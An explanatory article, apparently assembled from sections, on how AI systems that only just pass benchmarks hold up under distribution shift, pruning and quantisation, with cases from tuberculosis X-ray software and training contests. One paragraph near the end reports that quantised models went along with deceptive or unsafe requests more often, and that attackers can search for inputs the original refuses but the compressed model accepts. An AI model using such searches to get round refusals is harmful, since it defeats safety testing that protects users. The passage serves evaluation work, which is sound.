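# Robustness of AI systems that only just pass their benchmarks when conditions change

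## What a pass mark measures and what it leaves out

Developers and buyers usually judge whether an AI system is good enough by checking that it reaches a required score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. Many systems only just pass. Some developers stop training once a model reaches the required score; others shrink a finished model until it can barely maintain that score, or choose the cheapest candidate that passes. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings differ from those of the test. A narrow pass does not show how robust a system is, and experiments on the question have had mixed results.

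Software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays is one example. In its 2014 target profile for a tuberculosis triage test, the World Health Organization (WHO) asks for 90% sensitivity (the software should flag 90 of every 100 people who have the disease) and 70% specificity (it should clear 70 of every 100 who do not). WHO (2025) revised its profiles for screening tests and kept the 90%. CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 100. The clinic chooses a cut-off, and patients who score above it go on to a laboratory test. In an evaluation of five such products, *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis* (2020), CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a cut-off of 50. The patients came from Dhaka in Bangladesh and had symptoms of tuberculosis, according to AuntMinnie's *AI could help diagnose TB in developing countries*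 (2021).

Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, ran the same version of CAD4TB on X-rays from 774 participants in a South African national survey, 258 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. At a cut-off of 50, the software would have found 64.0% of the confirmed cases. The researchers had to lower the cut-off to 3 to get back to 90%, which gave a specificity of 55.7%. The people in the two places were different. Nearly half of the South African sample had an abnormal X-ray and no symptoms, and at least 18% had HIV.

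Results for other products and countries are similar, with exceptions. In Uganda, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, estimated that the product qXR reached 79.1% sensitivity at its maker's recommended cut-off of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 89.9% at 0.1. These estimates assume that tuberculosis was present in 0.1% of people who scored below 0.1, whom the team did not ask for sputum. If the true share was 0.3%, the two figures drop to 65.6% and 74.5%. In Kenya, however, an earlier version of CAD4TB did better than the minimum. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* reports an estimated specificity of 83.3% at 95% sensitivity, with a cut-off that the researchers set on the Kenyan data. Software of this kind can therefore work well on a general population, but it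 is risky to rely on a cut-off in one place because it passed in another.

### Headroom and safety margin

The pass mark is the score a system must reach on an evaluation to be accepted, here 90% sensitivity. Headroom is how far the system's score on that evaluation exceeds the pass mark. The test distribution is the population of inputs from which the evaluation's items are drawn. A distribution shift is any difference between that population, or the conditions behind it, and the inputs or conditions in actual use. The ordinary score is the system's score on data from the test distribution, and the shifted score is its score on data gathered or altered to represent a distribution shift.

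The safety margin is how much conditions can change before the system's failures exceed what is acceptable. People easily confuse it with headroom. Headroom is a number of points on a score, with conditions held fixed, whereas the safety margin is an amount of change in the conditions. Two of the products in South Africa had the same sensitivity, 89.9%, at the cut-offs that Qin and colleagues picked to match WHO's target. Suppose that a different X-ray machine made every image score somewhat lower. A drop of nine points on CAD4TB's 100-point scale would have the same effect as raising the cut-off from 3 to 12, which takes sensitivity down to 81.0%. For Nexus CXR, a South African product, a drop of 0.06 on its scale from 0 to 1 would take sensitivity to 88.8%. A clinic that can live with 85% would still have a working system in the second case and not in the first. (The two scales need not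 correspond, so the comparison is rough.)

A system that scores exactly at the pass mark has a safety margin only if the pass mark is stricter than the use requires. If the pass mark is the worst performance that users can accept, any change in conditions that lowers the system's performance, even slightly, makes it unacceptable.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The test distribution is a joint probability distribution P(X, Y), where X is an input, such as an X-ray, and Y is the right answer, such as tuberculosis or no tuberculosis. A shift has occurred if the joint distribution in use differs from this one. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines shift this way for the gap between training data and test data, and the definition also applies to the gap between test and use. A joint distribution can be factored as P(X) times P(Y given X)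 or as P(Y) times P(X given Y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In an input shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between input and answer stays the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned to recognise chairs and bikes in photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings.

In a label shift, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. A third of the South African sample had tuberculosis, because the researchers took every confirmed case and only two uninfected people for each. In the survey from which they drew the sample, the rate was about 2%. At the cut-off of 3, roughly half of the people CAD4TB flagged in the sample had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 2%, about 4% of the people flagged would have it.

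The relation between input and answer can also change. Where many people have survived tuberculosis, a scarred lung is a less reliable sign of active disease. At a cut-off of 0.5, qXR correctly cleared 87.3% of uninfected people who had never had tuberculosis, but 37.3% of those who had. The relation also changes when the standard for a right answer changes. *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis* reports that software set to 90% sensitivity had 84% specificity when judged against human readings of the X-rays, and 62% when judged against laboratory tests for the bacteria. A team that tested the software against human readings and then used it to find bacteria would face this shift even if the X-rays stayed the same. Liu and colleagues concentrate on a narrower form, spurious correlation, in which a non-causal pattern in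 the training data does not hold later.

Label shift alone cannot explain why CAD4TB's sensitivity fell from 90% to 64%, because sensitivity depends on what infected people's X-rays look like, not on how many people are infected. The infected people in South Africa must have produced different scores from those in Dhaka. Milder disease among people without symptoms is a plausible reason, though Qin and colleagues do not isolate a cause.

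### Why optimised systems end up on the limit

Systems with little headroom are common for an economic reason. Write e for a system's error rate on the test, L for the highest error rate that the pass mark allows, and C(e) for the cost of building and running a system with that error rate. The developer's problem is to

minimise C(e) subject to e ≤ L.

Suppose that lower error always costs more. For any system whose error e is below L, a system with slightly more error would still pass and would cost less. The cheapest passing system therefore has e = L. In optimisation terms, the constraint is active, or binding.

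When a tuberculosis clinic raises the score at which it sends people for laboratory testing, it saves tests but misses more patients. The cut-off that reaches 90% sensitivity with the fewest tests is therefore the one with exactly 90%. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in Manila that faced this trade-off. The project began with a CAD4TB cut-off of 25, which sent 37.5% of participants for testing when the laboratory could take at most 35%. The team raised the cut-off to 28 after two weeks and to 32 nearly eight months later, in July 2023. Confirmed cases per 100 people screened fell from 4.9 to 4.2, and the higher cut-off may account for part of that.

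The argument assumes that a system only just passes. A general-purpose model may pass an easy test with plenty to spare because making it worse would save nobody any money, and another requirement, such as speed, may limit the design before the pass mark does.

Now suppose that the error rate in use is L + U, where U collects everything that differs between test and use. If U is centred on zero and as likely to be positive as negative, a system with e = L breaks its limit with probability 1/2. This is true however small U typically is. More generally, let U follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and mean d (the average harm that shifts do), and let the system have headroom h. Then

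P(limit broken) = Φ((d − h)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a limit of 10% error and a σ of 2 percentage points. With no headroom and no average harm, the probability is 50%. If shifts add one point of error on average it rises to 69%, and with two points to 84%. Two points of headroom bring it down to 16% when d is zero, and four points to about 2%. The formula counts breaches and ignores their size: in the 50% case the average overshoot, when there is one, is about 1.6 points. Sampling error in the test itself is a separate source of doubt.

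Engineers deal with the same problem through reliability-based design optimisation. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) explains that the best design usually lies on the boundary of what the constraints permit. The method moves the design inwards to balance cost against safety. The designer replaces the constraint "e ≤ L" with "the probability that e exceeds L is at most ε", for some small ε.

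Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, quantified the argument for a pair of telecommunication satellites. They first maximised the time that one satellite can hold its position on the propellant it carries. The best design had a lifetime of 20.43 years and was exactly at two of its five upper limits, those on propellant and the duration of the climb to final orbit. They then varied 18 quantities at random, including thruster efficiency and initial mass. They estimated that the design would break each of those two limits about half the time and the other three, which had slack, practically never. Next, they tightened the two limits by one, two and three standard deviations and optimised again.

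| Design | Climb limit broken | Propellant limit broken | Lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50.45% | 50.30% | 20.43 |
| Margin of 1 standard deviation | 17.70% | 16.39% | 20.08 |
| Margin of 2 standard deviations | 1.46% | 1.89% | 19.74 |
| Margin of 3 standard deviations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 |
| Direct limit on failure probability | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 |

The first four rows are close to the formula's values for d = 0, which are 50%, 16%, 2.3% and 0.1%. A fixed margin of three standard deviations shortens the lifetime by a year, while limiting the failure probability directly shortens it by four months. This difference is a reason to model the uncertainty instead of relying on a blanket allowance such as the traditional factor of safety.

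These failures are simulated, and the engineers could specify a mean and a spread for each uncertain quantity. Buyers of AI systems seldom have such figures for U and have little reason to assume its mean is zero. Qin and colleagues took the cut-offs at which three products had exceeded 95% sensitivity in an earlier, mostly elderly sample and applied them to the South African X-rays. Sensitivity was 83% for qXR, 66% for CAD4TB and 76% for InferRead. Sensitivity fell for all three, but three products on one set of patients are weak evidence about shifts in general.

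### Designs tuned to expected disturbances

So far we have treated U as something that happens to a system from outside, but optimisation may also make the system more sensitive to it. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) proposes that systems tuned for high performance under expected disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones. Its model is a forest on a square grid. A spark lands at a random location, with a known probability for each, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer arranges trees and gaps to maximise the average number of trees that survive. The best layout has many firebreaks where sparks are likely and few where they are rare, and it saves over 90% of the grid's capacity. If sparks then start to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because more sparks hit the big blocks of trees that have no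 firebreaks. A single tree in a firebreak also lets the fire through. A randomly planted forest performs far worse at high density, but changing where the sparks land doesn't affect its performance.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, showed that part of this fragility comes from the designer's goal. Carlson and Doyle's designer cares only about the average yield. A designer who gives extra weight to large losses builds smaller blocks, and in one simulation this lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion. Newman and colleagues conjectured that such forests would also cope better with a change in the sparks, but did not test this.

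Carlson and Doyle warned that their model does not realistically represent any specific system, and the analogy with learned systems is loose. The model's forester knows the spark probabilities and places every tree, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters on examples, and what the network learns from them may be useful well beyond the test distribution. The theory also concerns designs at their peak. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers often "back off from the peak yield" to gain robustness, and a network whose training stopped at the pass mark may be closer to that situation than to the optimum. The theory better fits a network that engineers have compressed until its score is about to drop, because it has little spare capacity left. If so, two systems with the same score could respond quite differently to the same shift, depending on how they reached that score, though only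 experiments on trained networks can show whether they do.

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a barely passing system therefore faces three questions. Does the system have a safety margin, given how it came to pass the benchmark? Which changes does the margin cover, in what units is it measured, and what failure rate marks its limit? What test would reveal that the margin is missing before the system goes into use?

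## Checking a model whose training stopped at the target score

Contests in training speed produce models that barely reach their target score. The organisers fix a dataset and a target score, and whoever trains a model to that score fastest wins. The time taken is called time-to-accuracy. Entrants stop at the target because further training would only add to their time. Researchers have tested some of these models on new data, so the contests are a useful source of evidence about models that barely pass.

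### How the contests work

A neural network learns from its training data in small batches. Engineers can speed up training by using bigger batches or less precise arithmetic. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) explains that some of these shortcuts make the finished model less accurate on new data. A contest based on raw speed alone would reward those shortcuts, so DAWNBench measures how long a model takes to reach a target score.

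Coleman and colleagues ran DAWNBench, the first such contest with many entrants, at Stanford in 2018. Its main task used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The target was 93% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right class had to be among the model's five best guesses for 93% of held-out images. Google, Intel, fast.ai and others reached the target in less than 30 minutes by the April deadline, and later entries took under three minutes.

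MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite now run by the consortium MLCommons, adopted time-to-accuracy later that year. Its first round fixed the model and the training algorithm, whereas DAWNBench had let entrants choose them. The original target for image classification was 74.9% top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's best guess is right. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* lists a later target of 75.9%. Most of the current tasks involve language models. NVIDIA lists seven benchmarks in version 6.0, from June 2026, and the table shows the targets for six of them.

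| Task | Model | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | DeepSeek-V3 671B | Loss of 3.6 |
| Pretraining | GPT-OSS 20B | Loss of 3.34 |
| Pretraining | Llama 3.1 8B | Loss of 3.3 |
| Pretraining | Llama 3.1 405B | Loss of 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 70B | Loss of 0.925 |
| Recommendation | DLRM-dcnv2 | AUC of 0.8032 |

MLCommons listed the last three targets for version 5.0. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A model that always chose evenly among about 28 candidates would have a loss of 3.34. The rows are not comparable with each other. For instance, MLCommons explains that the Llama 3.1 405B task deliberately splits text into different units from those the model first learned, to make the model adapt. AUC is the probability that the recommender ranks an item the user clicked above one the user did not click.

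Nobody would use most of these language models. The DeepSeek-V3 task covers only a small slice of a full training run, according to MLCommons (2026), and NVIDIA's fastest entry in version 6.0 finished it in 2.02 minutes. MLPerf is now mainly a test of hardware, but it is still relevant here because training stops once a model reaches the target score, just as it does when a developer trains to a pass mark and then moves on.

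A model whose training stops at a target score can finish above it. Version 6.1 added a task in which a language model learns to write code by reinforcement learning, with a target accuracy of 0.69. Google reported a run that finished at 0.765. Contestants measure the score only at intervals, so the model probably improved a good deal between two measurements. An assessor should therefore ask for the final score rather than assume it equals the target.

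### Testing contest entries on new data

Coleman and colleagues wanted to know whether models that entrants had tuned heavily for speed still worked on data not used in training or in the contests. Neither contest had published its trained models, so the researchers reran the entrants' code. They then searched the photo site Flickr with the keywords for each ImageNet class, using only images from after 1 January 2014 to avoid overlap with ImageNet. A person checked whether each of the five most relevant results per class was correct. This gave 2,864 images in 886 of the 1,000 classes.

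For comparison, they used three standard networks that come pretrained in the PyTorch software library: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 (the number is the layer count). They also ran most DAWNBench entries five times to see how often each reached 93% on ImageNet.

| Model | Top-5 accuracy on the Flickr images | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 89.5% | – |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 92.2% | – |
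| Standard ResNet-152 | 93.2% | – |
| Entry: ResNet-50, one TPU | 92.6% | 100% |
| Entry: ResNet-50, one GPU server | 91.9% | 80% |
| Entry: ResNet-50, four GPU servers | 91.3% | 60% |
| Entry: ResNet-50, eight GPU servers | 91.5% | 100% |
| Entry: ResNet-50, sixteen GPU servers | 91.3% | 100% |
| Entry: AmoebaNet-D, one TPU | 91.3% | 100% |

The entries scored between 91.3% and 92.6%, compared with 92.2% for the standard ResNet-50. The largest shortfall, 0.9 points, amounts to 26 images. An MLPerf entry scored 77.6% on top-1 accuracy, and the standard ResNet-50 scored 77.4%.

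The translation results were similar. Coleman and colleagues tested two MLPerf models that translate between English and German, using sentences from a 2017 competition. For each model, they compared MLPerf's reference version with one that trained more than 50 times faster. They used BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. The faster version of GNMT scored 23.63 and the reference version 23.44. For Transformer, the scores were 26.78 and 26.60. These are averages over three runs, and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

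Coleman and colleagues concluded that optimising for time-to-accuracy does not sacrifice performance on new data. This is good evidence that optimising for speed did little harm, but much weaker evidence about whether a margin above the target score would have helped. The study compared models that reached a given score quickly with a standard ResNet-50 that reached a similar score, about 93% on ImageNet, more slowly. The translation comparison may have the same limitation, since MLPerf's reference versions exist to define how to reach the same target.

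The standard networks offer a hint about headroom. Suppose that a user needed 93% on the Flickr images as well. All six DAWNBench entries would have failed, by between 0.4 and 1.7 points, and so would the standard ResNet-50. ResNet-152, which has a higher ordinary score, would have passed with 93.2%. This fits the earlier argument that a system on its limit fails as soon as a shift does any harm at all. However, ResNet-152 is also a much deeper network, so its advantage need not come from headroom. (A later section deals with how well ordinary scores predict shifted ones.)

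The shift was also mild. Flickr photographs are similar to ImageNet images, and picking the most relevant search results probably favoured clear, typical pictures. The MLPerf entry was trained to a target of 74.9% top-1 accuracy and scored 77.6% on the new images, so the new images may even have been easier. A test with blurred images or a different kind of camera could have shown a larger difference between the models.

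The two DAWNBench entries that sometimes missed the target both used progressive resizing, which starts training on small versions of the images and moves to larger ones. Coleman and colleagues suspected that this technique makes reaching the target less reliable, though two other entries that used it succeeded every time. If a training recipe reaches the target in three runs out of five, the developer can present a model that passes, but retraining may not produce another.

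### What further training can do

Would the contest entries have been more robust if their training had continued? There is a theoretical reason to think that it can help, and it is easiest to see in a simple classifier. Suppose that each training example is a list of numbers x with a label y that is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a list of weights w and answers with the sign of w·x. The data are separable if some w gets every example right, so that y(w·x) > 0 for all of them. The classification margin is then

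γ = the smallest value of y(w·x)/‖w‖ over the training examples.

The margin γ is the distance from the classifier's decision boundary to the nearest training example. Moving a training example by less than γ cannot change how it is classified. Suppose there is one measurement, with the highest negative example at 0.40 and the lowest positive one at 0.60. Boundaries at 0.42 and 0.50 both classify every example correctly. If a new instrument reads 0.03 too high, the negative example moves to 0.43, which is misclassified with the first boundary but not with the second.

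Ordinary training tends to find a boundary with a large margin if it goes on for long enough. The usual loss for a linear classifier is the sum of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))) over the examples. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps adjusting the weights even after the classifier gets every training example right. By then, the adjustments come mainly from the examples nearest the boundary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the boundary approaches the one with the largest possible margin. They suggested that this could help explain why continued training is useful even when the loss on held-out data has begun to rise.

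With a fixed step size, the margin approaches its largest possible value very slowly. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps. At that rate, halving the gap that remains after 1,000 steps requires training to a million steps. For linear models with a closely related loss, they proved that larger steps improve the rate to log(t)/√t, which would cut the gap by a factor of about 16 between step 1,000 and step one million.

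This result is hard to apply to a deployed system because the proofs cover only linear models and some restricted kinds of network, and they describe what happens after training error reaches zero. A developer who stops at a target on held-out data may stop well before that, and a language model with a loss of 3.34 is far from predicting its training text perfectly. The margin also protects training examples against small changes, but a shift in use may be large and affect inputs unlike any in training.

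For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) studied classifiers whose training continued after they had stopped making errors on the training data. In the last layer, examples of the same class gradually became almost identical, while the averages of the different classes spread as far apart as they could, a pattern called neural collapse. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), the same experiments found that continued training improved both accuracy on new data and robustness.

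*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which greater neural collapse on the training data went with worse performance, both on test data and when researchers reused the network for another task. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes neural collapse as often beneficial, but presents no new test of that claim.

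The clearest case of harm from longer training involves adversarial training, a method for making a network resist deliberate, small alterations to its inputs. At each step the training program looks for the alteration δ, within a size limit ε, that raises the loss most, and adjusts the network to cope with it. In symbols, the developer chooses the network's weights to

minimise the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y).

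Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks overfit badly: as training continued, they kept getting better at resisting alterations of the training images but became much worse at resisting alterations of new ones. This happened on four image datasets, including ImageNet, and with two ways of measuring the size of an alteration. None of the several standard remedies for overfitting they tried did significantly better on its own than stopping training early. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that networks can in principle avoid the problem if the classes are well separated and the network is large enough, though some gap between performance on training data and on new data remains.

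Early stopping works as a remedy when the developer stops where robustness on held-out data is best. A developer who watches only the ordinary score may stop well before or well after that point, so Rice and colleagues' result does not justify stopping at the pass mark. Most of this work is also several years old and concerns classifiers, so it is a weak guide to how a current language model would respond to more training.

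### What to ask the developer for

Because longer training can help or harm, an assessor needs evidence about the particular model. The easiest evidence to get is the training curve, which shows the score at each evaluation until training stopped. DAWNBench required one from every entrant. If the curve was still climbing steeply at the end, more training would probably have raised the ordinary score. The curve should show accuracy as well as loss, since the two can move in different directions late in training. If the developer saved intermediate versions of the model, the assessor can test them on shifted data and plot those scores as a second curve.

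The assessor should also ask how many times the developer ran the same recipe with different random starting points, how many runs reached the pass mark, and how each did on shifted data. MLPerf requires ten runs per configuration for its GPT-OSS 20B task. MLCommons (2026) reduced the run-to-run variation in that task from about 15% to less than 5%, in part by evaluating every run on the same 1,024 samples. Using the same samples is sensible for comparing hardware, but an assessor who wants to know how a model handles other inputs also needs results on other samples.

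The most informative thing to request is a later checkpoint, a saved copy of the same model after further training. Both versions have the same design and training data, so comparing them on the same shifted data tests the effect of headroom in a way that Coleman and colleagues' study could not. The developer may have to plan a longer run from the start, since many training recipes shrink the adjustments to the model almost to zero by the scheduled end. If the later checkpoint does better under the shift, the developer stopped too soon and should supply that version. If its ordinary score is higher but its shifted score is lower, the earlier version is the safer choice, even though it has less headroom.

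## Checking a model compressed until it only just keeps its score

A developer can also produce a model that only just passes by shrinking a finished model that scores well until its score is about to drop. The smaller model is cheaper to run and scores almost the same on the ordinary test. Developers often cite that score as evidence that nothing important has changed. Experiments on image classifiers show that a heavily pruned network can keep its ordinary score but do worse when conditions change. For language models, the results depend on how far the developer compressed the model and what the researchers measured.

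### How pruning and quantisation work

A neural network computes its answers from weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pruning sets some of them to zero. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Accuracy usually falls a little, so the developer retrains what is left and prunes again. Weight pruning, which removes individual weights, saves memory but gives little extra speed on most hardware. Filter pruning removes whole units of the network, which makes it faster, but it can remove less of the network before accuracy falls too far.

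Quantisation keeps every weight and stores it less precisely. Suppose a developer wants to go from 16 bits per weight to 4. In a simple version, the program takes a small group of weights, finds the largest in absolute value and divides it by 7 to get a step size s. It then replaces each weight w with the whole number

q = round(w/s),

which lies between −7 and 7 and so fits in 4 bits. When the model runs, the computer uses s × q in place of w. If the largest weight in the group is 0.70, the step is 0.10 and a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.30. If the group contains one unusually large weight of 2.80, the step is 0.40. The weight of 0.33 then becomes 0.40, and a weight of 0.15 becomes zero. More refined methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to find out which rounding errors would do the most damage.

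Compression can make a model much smaller and faster. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the language model Qwen3-8B. The 4-bit version took up 3.8 gigabytes instead of 15.3 and produced 339 tokens (short pieces of text) per second instead of 110.

Compressing a model further usually saves more resources, so the acceptable model that uses the fewest is the one that has lost as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. The rules of MLPerf Inference, the companion to MLPerf Training, include such a tolerance. Vendors compete to run a trained model fast, and MLCommons usually requires them to keep at least 99% of the reference model's accuracy, or 99.9% in a stricter version of some tasks. If the reference model scores 80%, an entry must score at least 79.2%, or 79.92% in the stricter version.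 Keeping more accuracy than required does not improve an entry's ranking. The rule applies only to the benchmark's own data, so it does not limit how much accuracy an entry may lose on other data.

### Pruned image classifiers on corrupted images

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network that keeps its ordinary score after pruning also keeps its score when conditions change. They trained each network to completion, removed a fixed share of its weights, starting with the least important, and retrained the rest with the original settings for the same number of passes through the data. They repeated the pruning and retraining to get smaller and smaller versions.

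To compare the versions, they defined the prune potential, the largest share of weights that can go while accuracy stays within a tolerance. For a network with weights θ and data from a distribution D,

P(θ, D) = the largest value of 1 − (weights kept)/(all weights),
subject to: error of the pruned network on D − error of the original on D ≤ δ.

Liebenwein and colleagues set δ to 0.5 percentage points. A network's prune potential can vary with D, so they computed it on ordinary test images and then separately for each of a set of corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at the middle of five severity levels. (A later section covers corruption benchmarks.) The table shows their results for removing the smallest weights. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

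| Network | Training data | Ordinary images | Corrupted images, average | Corrupted images, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |

The original ResNet18 misclassified 30.24% of ordinary ImageNet test images. With 85.8% of its weights removed, it misclassified 30.39%, which is within the half-point tolerance. It kept 99.8% of its original accuracy, enough to pass a 99% rule like the one in MLPerf Inference. But on corrupted images, the average prune potential was only 63.6%. A developer who pruned to that level would keep 36.4% of the weights, about two and a half times the 14.2% that the ordinary test seemed to justify. For at least one corruption the prune potential was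 zero, meaning that even the most lightly pruned version lost more than half a point. Testing on more ordinary images would not have revealed this, because the pruned network performs well on them. This is even clearer for VGG16, whose error on ordinary images fell by a full point when about 98% of its weights were removed.

Prune potential is a share of weights, so it does not tell an assessor how much accuracy the over-pruned network loses. For that, Liebenwein and colleagues used the excess error, the amount by which a network's error rises under a shift:

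excess error = error on shifted data − error on ordinary data.

Suppose the original and pruned networks both have 9% error on ordinary images, but on corrupted images the original has 20% and the pruned network 22%. Their excess errors are 11 and 13 points, and the two-point difference is the additional harm from pruning. For ResNet20, the measured difference, averaged over the corruptions, reached more than two points with weight pruning and three with filter pruning. The difference tended to grow as more weights were removed. These average losses are moderate, but the loss on a single corruption can be much larger.

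An assessor could not have told VGG16 and WRN16-8 apart by their ordinary prune potential, since both could lose 98% of their weights with no visible effect on the ordinary score. Under corruption, the prune potential of VGG16 fell by 17 points and that of WRN16-8 by two. The first section raised the possibility that a network compressed to its limit has no spare capacity for unexpected inputs. These results fit that idea for some networks, but WRN16-8 apparently had capacity to spare even at 98%. Liebenwein and colleagues suggest this may be because it has fewer and wider layers than the others. One filter-pruned network, DenseNet22, even had a higher average prune potential on corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

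A pruned network can copy most of the original's behaviour and still lose accuracy on the harder images. When the researchers added random noise to the images, the pruned networks agreed with their originals more often than a separately trained network of the same design did.

Training on corrupted images removed much of the problem. In a second set of CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers used eight corruptions in both training and retraining and tested on others. VGG16 then had an average prune potential of 97.0% on the new corruptions, with a worst case of 96.8%. For ResNet20, the worst case rose from zero to 72.6%. Filter pruning benefited less, and the worst case for filter-pruned VGG16 remained zero. The test was also lenient, because every new corruption belonged to the same four broad types as the training ones (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). Liebenwein and colleagues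 expected larger losses from a different type of shift.

They drew four guidelines from this work:

- Do not prune if unexpected shifts may occur in use.
- Prune moderately if you know only some of the shifts in advance.
- Prune fully only if you can account for every shift during training and pruning.
- Include altered data in the retraining, since this raises the prune potential.

The first guideline is stricter than the evidence requires, given how well WRN16-8 did, and few developers can rule out unexpected shifts. It is more practical to treat the ordinary prune potential as an upper limit and look for the largest amount of pruning that also passes on shifted data.

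### Compressed language models can change their answers and keep their score

Developers of language models usually quantise rather than prune, and they rarely report more than the change in average accuracy. That change is the share of items that the compressed model newly gets right minus the share that it newly gets wrong. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calls the sum of these two shares churn. He collected public item-by-item results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model and its original on the same task, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, and the median churn was 12.0%. The two models had identical scores in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

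In the most extreme of these cases, a compressed model with 7 billion parameters answered 198 questions on one subject. It lost 34 that the original had answered correctly and gained 34 others, so the score did not change. If the lost questions were of a recognisable kind, and that kind were twice as common in use, the compressed model would lose 68 questions out of 232 and gain 34, which would put it almost 15 points behind the original. If the lost and gained questions were a random mixture, a similar shift would not cause this drop. Churn therefore shows how large a loss the score could hide, but it doesn't by itself show that compression has made a model less robust. Someone has to read the changed items to find out whether they have anything in common.

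Newer methods disturb models less. Median churn was 13.7% in community-made versions of models from 2023 and 4.8% in one vendor's more recent releases. People chose which results to publish, so these may not represent quantised models in general. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had stated beforehand how large a difference would count as negligible, and none released item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim.

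The losses can also be very uneven across tasks. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-4B with three quantised versions, on about 300 items per benchmark. With the simplest 4-bit method, the model followed explicit instructions almost as well as before (82.3% compared with 83.3%). On ordinary requests from real users, which are often vague, its success rate fell from 66.0% to 57.7%. The rate at which it went along with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. It also complied with slightly more unsafe requests, but that rise of 4.3 points could easily be chance with so few items. AWQ did better on most of these measures. (A later section deals with safety benchmarks.)

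Compression to the same 4-bit format left a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, close to unusable, but a developer who ran only multiple-choice tests would have seen little of the damage. On those tests, the model lost five points on hard science questions and gained three on truthfulness. When it had to write its answers, its success rate on programming problems fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. On one set of prompts, the share of replies so repetitive that the researchers counted them as incoherent rose from 3% to 42%.

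Agnihotri and colleagues also showed that an attacker can search for inputs that the original model tends to refuse and the quantised one tends to accept. The effect was modest by their main measure, but it means that a security test of the original model is not enough to clear the compressed one.

### Which abilities fail first

If compression always damaged the same abilities first, assessors would know where to look. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, tested this on eight models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They damaged each model in seven ways, four random (such as adding noise to the weights) and three used in practice (two pruning methods and GPTQ). After each dose of damage they measured 16 tasks in up to four answer formats. For each task they calculated c, the share of the original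 above-chance accuracy that remained, and fitted the formula

c ≈ exp(−n × h).

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of the task. If one task is twice as fragile as another, damage that leaves 90% of the performance on the less fragile task leaves 81% on the more fragile one.

The order of failure was much the same whatever the damage. Within a model, the fragilities under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90, and those under compression and random damage 0.875. Three properties predicted which items would go first:

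- **A narrow lead for the right answer.** Tasks failed earlier if the undamaged model gave the correct answer only slightly more probability than the best wrong one.
- **Rarity.** Among capital cities, the model kept those that often appear together with their country in a large collection of text, and lost the rarer ones.
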